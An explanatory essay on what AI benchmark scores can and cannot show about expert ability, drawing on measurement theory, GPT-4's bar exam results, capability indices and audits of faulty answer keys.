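# Does passing a benchmark show that an AI system can work like a human expert?

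## What does a benchmark score measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The practice dates from the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA adopted a common routine of training a system on one part of a dataset, testing it on the rest and reporting the accuracy. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, contrasts older benchmarks, which measured well-defined things such as accuracy at reading handwritten digits, with current ones that carry labels like "reasoning" or "harmlessness".

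Most current benchmarks test large language models, which learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and operate software. Developers usually publish a set of scores with each new model. Readers turn those scores into capability claims, which are statements about what a system can do beyond what the score records. The claim that a system can work like a human expert is one of the largest of these.

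### One item, from prompt to score

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, is a simple example. The evaluator's software inserts each question and its options into a template of instructions. In one template, shown in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the model must think step by step and finish with a line such as "Answer: C". A short program finds that line in the reply, compares the letter with the key, and records a 1 if they match or a 0 if they don't. The final score is the average over all the questions, so a model with 150 right answers scores 75.8%, and each question is worth about half a percentage point.

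Because a model's answers vary from run to run, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests most models on this benchmark 16 times and averages the scores. An answer in the wrong format gets no credit. For this reason, one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Its score depended on both its knowledge of science and its ability to follow a formatting instruction, and the average alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

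An average score also doesn't show how consistently a system solves the same problem. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two puzzle sets. One set had word problems about small tables of data, and the other had logical arguments to mark as valid or invalid. Across repeated attempts at the same problem, results were fairly consistent for the table problems but varied more for the arguments. That difference matters to a user who needs the right answer every time, so some evaluators also report pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k tries) and pass^k (the chance of success in all k).

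### What each format can grade

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade without dispute, but they test recognition, and most professional work doesn't begin with a list of options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge with ten options per question, where guessing would score 10%. The options evidently contain cues to the right answer. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that sees the question does not necessarily rely on those cues.

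Their comparison of grading methods is more damaging to multiple choice. They measured how well each method's grades agreed with whether one small model could actually solve hard mathematics problems, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the model got wrong when it had to produce the answer itself. Using a second model to compare the answers the first model wrote itself with a reference answer scored 0.97.

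It is less clear whether the format also distorts comparisons between models. Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank when the answer options were removed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on 150 questions in both formats. It found the same relative patterns in each and treated the multiple-choice accuracies as upper bounds.

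Short-answer questions give the system no options to choose from. The system produces a number, a formula or a name, and a program compares it with a stored answer. In mathematics, the program can check whether two expressions are equal even if they look different. Where wording varies too much for fixed rules, a second language model can do the comparison. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the method statement of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, includes a set of 1,000 difficult questions graded this way. The format only suits questions whose answer is short and settled in advance, and a right answer gets full marks however the system arrived at it.

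For programming, evaluators run the submitted code against tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public software projects, gives a system a description of a fault. A solution passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. This checks whether the software behaves as intended, which is much closer to real work than answering a multiple-choice question. The tests don't measure whether a colleague could read or maintain the code, and they may themselves be wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the set, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. This means about one in six problems in the whole benchmark has faulty tests, even if every unaudited problem is sound.

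Reports, legal memos and financial analyses have no answer key, so graders use a rubric, a list of requirements that the work must meet. One benchmark in the Artificial Analysis suite has 100 tasks that each require an answer drawn from a long PDF. A model checks each answer against its rubric and gives credit only if the answer meets every requirement. Rubrics make it possible to grade long work at scale, but graders don't check for requirements that the rubric leaves out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that model graders give varying verdicts and need calibration against human experts, who may disagree with each other about whether research is comprehensive.

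Paired comparison avoids the need for an absolute standard. A judge, human or machine, looks at two pieces of work on the same task and picks the better one. Many such verdicts can produce Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two ratings gives the expected win rate, so a 100-point lead on the usual chess scale means winning about 64% of the time. Judges can often tell which of two reports is better without being able to explain why, so the method captures qualities that rubrics miss. A high rating doesn't show that the work is good enough to use, because the best of ten bad reports would also win its comparisons.

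Evaluators can sometimes use a grading practice that people already trust. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they applied to the human contestants, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Few professions have such a well-developed grading practice, and expert graders are slow and expensive.

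### Agents, baselines and worn-out tests

Many tests of longer work involve an agent, a model that takes many steps with tools to finish a task. In Anthropic's example of flight booking, the agent may end with a message that it has booked the flight, but the score depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. Scoring rules can wrongly fail good work here too. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed an item on one such test because it found a loophole in the airline policy and arrived at a better solution for the customer than the test's design allowed for.

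A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed the result by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. An agent's score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a firm that runs the same model in its own software may get a better or worse result.

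A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. On SimpleBench, a set of questions that catch out hasty reasoning, models had come close to the average human baseline by May 2026. That baseline comes from average people, so it doesn't show how models compare with experts. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes human baselines as often unavailable or inconsistently measured.

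Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student taking an exam after being given the questions. The student may know the subject, but the mark is no longer good evidence that they do.

A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. GPQA, for example, took unusually long to saturate but had done so by spring 2026. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. They don't consider this bad in itself, since on a well-made test it may mean that systems have mastered the task.

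Test makers respond with harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of questions from academics at the edge of their fields. Its makers tried every question on leading models before including it, and they intended scores to be low. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that in early 2025 GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%, while chatbots scored above 90% on popular tests. Much of that gap came from how people chose the questions.

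### From a score to a job

People rarely stop at the score. They build a series of claims on it, each larger than the last:

1. The system got these items right.
2. It would get other items like them right.
3. It has the ability named in the benchmark's title.
4. It can do a professional task that calls for that ability.
5. It can do the job.

A benchmark score shows only how well the system answered these questions under these conditions. Estimating how well it would answer similar questions is a sampling problem. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, for example, are only a sample of those its makers could have written. Two models can therefore differ clearly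 on those 198 questions without showing a clear difference in generalized accuracy.

Attributing an ability takes evidence of another sort, and more items from the same source may not supply it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows why with a legal example. Suppose a model does well on a set of legal questions, each with the relevant text attached. One could describe its success as general legal reasoning, as skill at answering questions about supplied text, or as recognition of patterns in questions from familiar sources. All of these descriptions fit every item on the test. They come apart when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding current authorities, comparing them and citing them correctly. (Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.)

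Some claims about what a score measures beyond the test items can be tested directly. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes a method called ADeLe, which rates how much a task demands on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. It profiles models on the same dimensions and then predicts their results on new tasks. Those predictions can be wrong, so their success is evidence that the profile captures something beyond the original items.

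The benchmark tested a model, whereas a law firm uses a product built on that model, has a lawyer review the output, and bears the consequences of any remaining errors. Reynolds recalls that vendors advertised their legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because the tools retrieved real documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had relied on the tools' design rather than a benchmark score, but neither could replace evidence of how the finished product answered lawyers' queries.

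A job involves more than a single task. Epoch AI observes in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that most benchmarks cover narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems or writing reports, and that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. A few evaluations test broader work. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from freelancing platforms and has people grade the AI's work against a human's. At Andon Café, an AI agent owns and runs a real café. This is closer to a case study than to a benchmark, and Epoch AI expects more evaluations to take that form.

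So each link needs its own evidence, and Reynolds adds that the pieces of evidence have to connect. A laboratory might show that a model answers legal questions well, and a firm might show that its lawyers produce sound memos with an AI product. Both studies could be right even if the firm's result doesn't depend on the laboratory's. The firm would then have good reason to trust its procedure, but it wouldn't have shown that the benchmark predicts good memos.

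### Two readings of a high score

Researchers disagree about how far up this chain a set of high scores can support a claim. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue for a generous reading. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they start from how people judge one another's general intelligence, which is by performance across many domains and at rising levels of difficulty rather than by a single definitive test. Their expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning, and they hold that leading models already meet it. They don't think errors refute the claim, because people also have false memories and biases.

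Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, even across fields that seem to have little in common, which lends this view some support. Epoch AI raises the possibility of an underlying general factor, somewhat like IQ. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that many imperfect tests of mathematics can together give a better estimate of mathematical ability than any one of them. On this view, high scores across many hard and varied tests are the best available sign of expert ability, and a critic who dismisses them needs another explanation for why one system does well on all of them.

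There are other explanations. Epoch AI itself suggests that companies may simply gather training data for each field separately and improve their models in all of them with every release. Kearns found that standard statistical methods tend to extract a factor that mostly tracks model size, though an analysis that separated size from ability better predicted results on tests it hadn't used.

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 NeurIPS keynote lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a model can do in the real world. The model may have seen the items in training, pieced together an answer from similar ones, or found a shortcut. Exams written for people also rest on assumptions about human minds that may not hold for a machine with an enormous memory, so a medical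 licensing exam can be a poor test of a model even if it is a fair test of a student.

Mitchell's own experiments give the argument some support. Mitchell and Martha Lewis changed the order of the alphabet in letter puzzles on which GPT-3 had matched or beaten people. People solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, but the GPT models did substantially worse. In a later study of visual puzzles, Mitchell's group asked solvers to state the rule behind each answer. When their answers were correct, the reasoning models tested, including OpenAI's o3, stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Those models are well behind the current ones, and newer models may not fail in these ways. Even so, accuracy on the original puzzles could not have revealed either problem. But a handful of puzzle studies can't establish the stronger claim of "rarely"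 for professional work.

The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. Chen and colleagues defend a claim about general intelligence and explicitly set aside reliability and profitability as standards for it. Someone could accept their whole argument and still not know whether a given system's legal memos are fit to send to a client.

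## When does a score justify a claim about ability?

Psychologists faced this question about people long before anyone asked it about machines. They cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have to infer them from answers and behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out what justifies such an inference, and AI researchers still build on their account.

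Some testers don't need to argue that a score reflects an underlying ability. An employer who wants to use a wooden-block puzzle to choose workers can compare their scores with their later output. Psychologists call that output the criterion, the outcome outside the test that the score should predict. If the correlation is strong enough, the employer doesn't need to know what the puzzle measures. A test can also be a fair sample of the thing of interest, as when a teacher draws 20 words from a spelling list. Construct validity becomes the issue when nobody accepts any one outcome or set of tasks as an adequate definition of the quality being tested, as with "legal ability" or "mathematical reasoning".

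Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Anyone can use the test to predict sweating without a theory. A psychologist who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety is making a larger claim, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. The psychologist would then look for other correlations we would expect if the test measured anxiety, such as with friends' ratings of how tense the students are. If scores have almost nothing to do with social class or career aims, the ambition explanation also becomes less plausible.

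Some later theorists held that validity depends on the claim someone bases on a score, and on the consequences of acting on it, rather than on the test alone. They included Samuel Messick, who led work on validity at the US testing organisation ETS until 1998. On this view, the same exam result can be good evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for an ambitious one. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the view to AI and acknowledges that not every theorist shares it.

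Michael Kane turned the idea into a working method, and *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* set out an early version. The tester writes down every inference between the score and the final decision, then looks for evidence for and against each. Kane spent eight years as director of research for the US National Conference of Bar Examiners, so the bar exam is a natural test case for the method.

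### Four steps from the bar exam to legal practice

The claim "it passes the bar exam, so it can practise law" has had a real case to test it since March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4. OpenAI announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test that most US candidates take, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the score as 297 out of 400, above Arizona's high pass mark of 273. Katz, Bommarito and Gao, who helped run the test, wrote that the findings showed the potential of such models to support legal services. A statement in Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center collaborate on GPT 4 evaluation paper* went further, saying that the exam "demonstrates the kind of skills that lawyers need in the real world".

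Kane's method divides the argument from a score to a conclusion about ability into four inferences. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists them as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implications. Implications refers to the decision that someone makes based on the score.

Half the marks on the Uniform Bar Exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice half 50 more times under varying settings. It got 75.6% right on average, compared with 75.7% in the original test, so the multiple-choice result was replicated.

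The evidence for the essay marks is weaker. Official graders train together, follow detailed guidance for each question, and practise on a shared set of 30 essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues instead graded GPT-4's essays themselves, by comparing them with sample answers from candidates who had passed in Maryland. Nobody had published the marks those samples received. The researchers also knew at first which essays came from GPT-4, although they later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers. None of this shows that the essay mark was too high. With OpenAI's reported total of 298, GPT-4 would still have passed at 270, the most common pass mark, unless official graders had taken more than 28 points off its 140 for the essays.

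The "top 10%" claim was much less well supported. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. Martínez found that the figure matched a chart from a February sitting in Illinois, where most candidates were retaking the exam after failing in July. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile. Martínez then estimated its standing among first-time candidates and among those who passed.

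| GPT-4's estimated percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row comes from arithmetic. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and fail, and about 62% score below GPT-4. Without those who fail, GPT-4 beats 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%. These estimates are approximate because they assume that scores follow a bell curve. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected the lower ranking. Even so, the last row is the better comparison with lawyers, since nearly all of them have passed the exam. On the written half, which is closer to what lawyers do, GPT-4 was well below the middle of the candidates who passed.

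Generalization is the step from these questions to others like them. For people, bar examiners check it by comparing different parts of the exam, and Kane (2009) reports that candidates' scores on the morning and afternoon halves of the multiple-choice section are strongly related. A language model's score also varies with the prompt, a source of variation that candidates don't have. When Martínez gave GPT-4 only the instruction to answer the question, it got 70.9% right. With worked examples and a carefully written prompt, it got 79.5% right on the same questions. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

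Multiple-choice bar questions are still used to benchmark AI, and the test suite in *Thomson* (2026) includes 608 of them. A high score on them doesn't show that a model would pass bar exams everywhere. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models wrote essays for the Thai bar exam, where the pass mark is 15 out of 30. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, while the other five scored between 8 and 12. Of 42 human candidates, 15 passed. The session had only three questions, so misreading one could decide the outcome. Thai law is also very different from the law on the US exam, and some readers would consider this a different test altogether.

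The claim that a system can practise law is weakest at extrapolation, the step from test tasks to real work. Kane doesn't make that claim even for people. A licence to practise, Kane writes, certifies that a new lawyer has met basic requirements and doesn't predict how well the lawyer will perform. The exam tests knowledge and skills that are "necessary but not sufficient". A lawyer who doesn't know contract law will put clients at risk, but one who does may still negotiate poorly. So a low score is a good reason to keep someone out of the profession, but a high score removes only that reason and doesn't show that a person or an AI system can practise law.

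Kane's *The Role of Licensure Tests* also explains why bar examiners haven't simply measured whether scores predict good practice. Lawyers do such varied work that nobody has a fair overall measure of its quality, and the records that are easy to get, such as income and awards, reflect other things. People who fail also never practise, so no one can compare their work with that of people who pass. Researchers who did compare practising lawyers' exam results with ratings of their effectiveness found little relationship. This counts against using the exam to predict performance, but it doesn't show how the people who failed would have done.

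One difference between exams and practice is that someone has already prepared the exam question for the AI system. The question sets out the relevant facts and says what to decide, whereas a client may leave out the fact that matters most. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that current legal benchmarks test reasoning on material that a lawyer has, in effect, already prepared. If so, scores may be a reasonable guide to how well a model will serve a lawyer who prepares the material, but how they relate to results for someone without a lawyer is unknown. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, most strong models scored higher on judicial exam questions than on legal consultation, which gives some support to this argument. However, both are still tests, and neither measures what happened to a client.

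Decision is the last inference, and it depends on much more than the score. A US state that licenses a new lawyer normally also requires a law degree and a character check. Kane points out that a degree programme can assess a project that takes months, which an exam of a day or two can't. A law firm that wants a model to draft leases for a lawyer to review faces a much smaller decision than a state considering whether to let the model advise the public alone. The firm could use a test written for that one purpose and wouldn't need the bar exam.

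### Why an exam may work for people and not for machines

A common defence of exams for people is that they don't have to test everything. Human abilities tend to go together, so someone who can answer a hard question on property law can probably also write a letter and follow an instruction. Candidates also arrive with years of education and ordinary adult experience. An AI system might have the tested skill without the other abilities or the background that a human candidate would bring.

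The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long distinguished between performance, which is what a system does on a particular task, and competence, which is the wider ability we would expect of a person who performed the same way. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) used chess programs as an example. They could beat any human player, but they couldn't explain why a type of move was good or teach a beginner, as a strong human player could. He also gave the example of image-labelling programs of that time, which could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy but might also label a collage of baby parts in the wrong places as "baby".

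Both examples describe systems much narrower than today's, and a current language model will explain its answers at length. The part about observers is more durable. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks holds that people who watch an AI system do a task immediately estimate its competence at related tasks, and usually guess far too high, because their only model is a person.

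GPT-4's 2023 results show how such a guess can go wrong. According to Martínez, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 improved on the previous model, GPT-3.5, by 80 percentile points on the bar exam, by 40 on the law school admission test, and not at all on the writing section of a general graduate admission test. GPT-4 also scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an English literature exam for secondary school students. Very few people would do so well on the bar exam and so badly on the literature exam.

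But the first half of the defence is weaker than it sounds, because human abilities don't always go together closely either. Kane describes what test researchers call task specificity, where a student may research one legal issue superbly but miss the point of a closely related one. US medical examiners spent three years trying to build a reliable test in which students attended to real patients. When different observers rated the same student with different patients, they agreed no more often than chance. If people's performance varies that much between similar tasks, a general tendency for abilities to go together isn't enough on its own to justify trusting an exam.

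The bar exam is only one of the checks on a new lawyer, and the others justify more of our confidence. Nearly everyone who takes it has been through law school, and supervisors and clients know how to look for the weaknesses that remain. An AI system hasn't been to law school, and nobody has comparable experience of its weaknesses, which may also change with the next version. This is a good reason to test directly for the abilities the exam doesn't measure, but it doesn't show that AI systems lack them. Some models may well have them for some tasks.

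### What benchmark makers say they measure

AI researchers have often been less careful than bar examiners, who publish a modest account of what their exam is for. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised the habit of treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general ability. They argued that a dataset with particular contents can't serve as a broad measure of progress just because the field treats it as one. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) extends the criticism to professional certification exams, which may measure skill at taking tests more than professional competence.

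Raji and colleagues wrote a position paper. To find out how common the problems are, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model removed those that clearly didn't fit, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445.

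The reviewers recorded four things about each benchmark: the phenomenon it was supposed to measure, the task, the scoring metric, and the claim its makers drew from the results. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key.

Bean and colleagues found that most papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with several possible meanings or no clear one. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. The paper reports that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from existing benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources, though a later passage gives 38.2% for benchmarks and exams combined. Fewer than 10%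 used complete real-world tasks.

Reusing a test can change what it measures. AIME, a US mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. That is sensible for students, but it means a model's score on a benchmark built from AIME problems is weak evidence of how well it will handle the awkward numbers that engineers and accountants work with all the time.

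Just over half the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence for construct validity. The rest may still describe good tests. Coding the papers also took judgement. When a second reviewer coded 46 of them, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review covers academic benchmarks published up to 2024, not the private tests that companies run. It still shows that readers can't assume someone has checked whether a benchmark measures the ability in its title.

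Salaudeen and colleagues offer a way to use imperfect tests. They first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which can be observed directly, or a construct, which cannot. Suppose a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Salaudeen and colleagues consider this reasonable evidence for the criterion claim that the system will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a construct claim, and it goes much further beyond the olympiad result. Supporting it would require evidence that the problems cover what expert reasoning involves and that success on them correlates with success on other measures of expert reasoning.

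They next ask whether the evidence supports the claim directly or through a construct. The argument "It solves olympiad problems, so it can reason mathematically, so it can do linear algebra" reaches the same modest conclusion as before, but now depends on the doubtful middle step. A direct check is better when it is easy to do, and here anyone with the textbook can run one.

In legal work, by the same distinction, "This system has good legal judgement" is a construct claim. "Supervising lawyers at this firm will accept nine in ten of its lease summaries without changes" is a criterion claim, and a month of records could disprove it. A benchmark result that can't establish expert reasoning may still be good evidence for a narrower claim, and Salaudeen and colleagues don't conclude that people should throw out such a benchmark.

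### Do high scores on many tests settle it?

A defender of benchmarks can reply that this argument considers each test in isolation, although scores on different tests rise and fall together. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding, its rank on many tests may also predict its rank at work.

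The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on this agreement to put models and benchmarks on a single scale of general capability. It includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. If enough students took both exams, their results show which was harder, and the examiners can then adjust everyone's marks. The index treats models as the students and benchmarks as the exams.

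Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model's capability C to its expected score on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D, its expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better for telling apart models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can separate models over a wider range, though less sharply.

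*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, presents the procedure for estimating these values. It estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing values that fit the observed scores. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model's value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values.

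An index that combines many benchmarks is less affected by a single faulty one, and it can compare models released years apart, after the older tests have saturated. But it hides differences between models with similar totals. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Anthropic's models did better on software benchmarks than their index values suggested and worse on mathematics, although the mathematics gap had nearly closed in the two latest models covered. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also identifies a problem with placing people on the scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It instead gives each test taker four abilities.

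It is also unclear why benchmark results agree. Epoch AI warns that the agreement depends heavily on the range of models compared. One set of results in its comparison runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Most buyers are choosing among models released in the same year, where benchmark results may agree much less. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same problem in tests for children. Older children should do better on an intelligence test, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age would be suspect, because it would measure hardly anything except age.

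Size can play the same role in language models as age does in children, as Kearns found with standard statistical methods. One of them, factor analysis, explains a table of scores by a few hidden abilities but doesn't account for model size. Another, which computer scientists use, starts from size or a similar measure but treats every score as exact, so it also fits the errors in particular tests. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two by assuming that size influences a set of hidden capabilities, which influence the scores, and by allowing for measurement error.

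The combined model predicted results on unused tests more accurately, which suggests that benchmark scores reflect real capabilities and that careful statistics can estimate those capabilities better. But the results it predicted were also benchmark scores.

The index has the same limit because its only data are benchmark results. In most benchmarks, someone has chosen the problem, written it out in full and decided in advance how to grade the answer. If professional work differs from all of them in the same way, because the client's problem is vague or facts are missing, the results of 41 benchmarks can agree perfectly without revealing the difference. More tests of the same kind make the estimate of test performance more precise but add little evidence about performance at work.

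A rank correlation also has the same weakness as Elo ratings, because an index could put five draft contracts in the right order even if a senior lawyer would reject them all.

A benchmark index could still become trustworthy evidence about work. Cronbach and Meehl describe how Alfred Binet's early intelligence tests won acceptance because they tended to agree with teachers' judgements of their pupils. By the 1950s psychologists trusted the tests more, and when a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, they looked for an explanation other than a bad test. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports a similar agreement between its index and an outside measure. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR uses to express how long a task a model can complete. The time horizon is a more demanding measure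 than most benchmarks, but it is also based on a set of test tasks.

The missing evidence has to come from outcomes, as it did in a trial of medical advice to the public. For legal work, researchers could have a dozen models with known index values draft memos for the same real cases. Supervising lawyers would then accept or reject each memo without knowing which model wrote it. Comparing models only a few points apart would be most useful.

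## How far can the score itself be trusted?

A gap of a few points between two models may come from the test rather than the models. The answer key may be wrong, or one model may have had better supporting software or seen the questions in training. An average score can also hide how often a system fails when it repeats a task.

### When the answer key is wrong

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist days. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them, but a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was 42% of the original 350, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

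Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical. All scores rose after the correction, and the models' ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest.

Older scores look different in this light. In the three easier tiers, 128 of the original 300 problems needed correction or removal. If every one of those faults made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57%. Tech Jack Solutions, which couldn't confirm the test settings, gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 52% on those tiers before the correction. That looks like a model that can solve half the problems, but it may have been solving nearly all of the sound ones. (Some of the faults were probably milder than this, so 57% is a rough ceiling.)

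Faulty items usually lower good models' scores, but they can also put a worse model ahead of a better one. Suppose 10 of 100 items have wrong answer keys. One model answers every item correctly but scores 90, because its answers to the faulty items are marked wrong. Another model gets only 88 of the sound items right, but on five of the faulty ones it gives the same wrong answer as the key, perhaps because it makes the same mistake as the question writer or saw the key in training. It scores 93. Without the faulty items, the first model would score 100% and the second 97.8%.

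A model's wrong answer probably rarely matches an error in the answer key on FrontierMath, where the answer is often a long number that nobody would reach by accident. A match is much more likely on a multiple-choice test, where a model that gets the question wrong has a fair chance of picking the option that the key wrongly marks as right. Errors in a question's wording matter too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a public problem with a mistake in its statement. Several models had correctly answered the problem as it was written.

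FrontierMath isn't unusual. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For each task, the agent read the instructions, the answer or grading tests, and the setup of any software environment. It looked for instructions that left out something the grader required, environments that lacked a necessary tool, and graders that rejected good answers or accepted bad ones. It reported a major issue in 25.7% of tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

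Human reviewers checked 56 of the agent's major findings. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for all its major findings, about one task in five would have a serious fault. The agent also missed 7 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at the command line, had fixed independently.

Wang and colleagues report major issues in 38.4% of professional tasks and 41.5% of medical tasks, compared with 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. They attribute the difference to more complicated environments and grading, which leave more room for unstated assumptions. So scores may need the most checking on the benchmarks that most resemble expert work, and the audit had already excluded tests with subjective grading.

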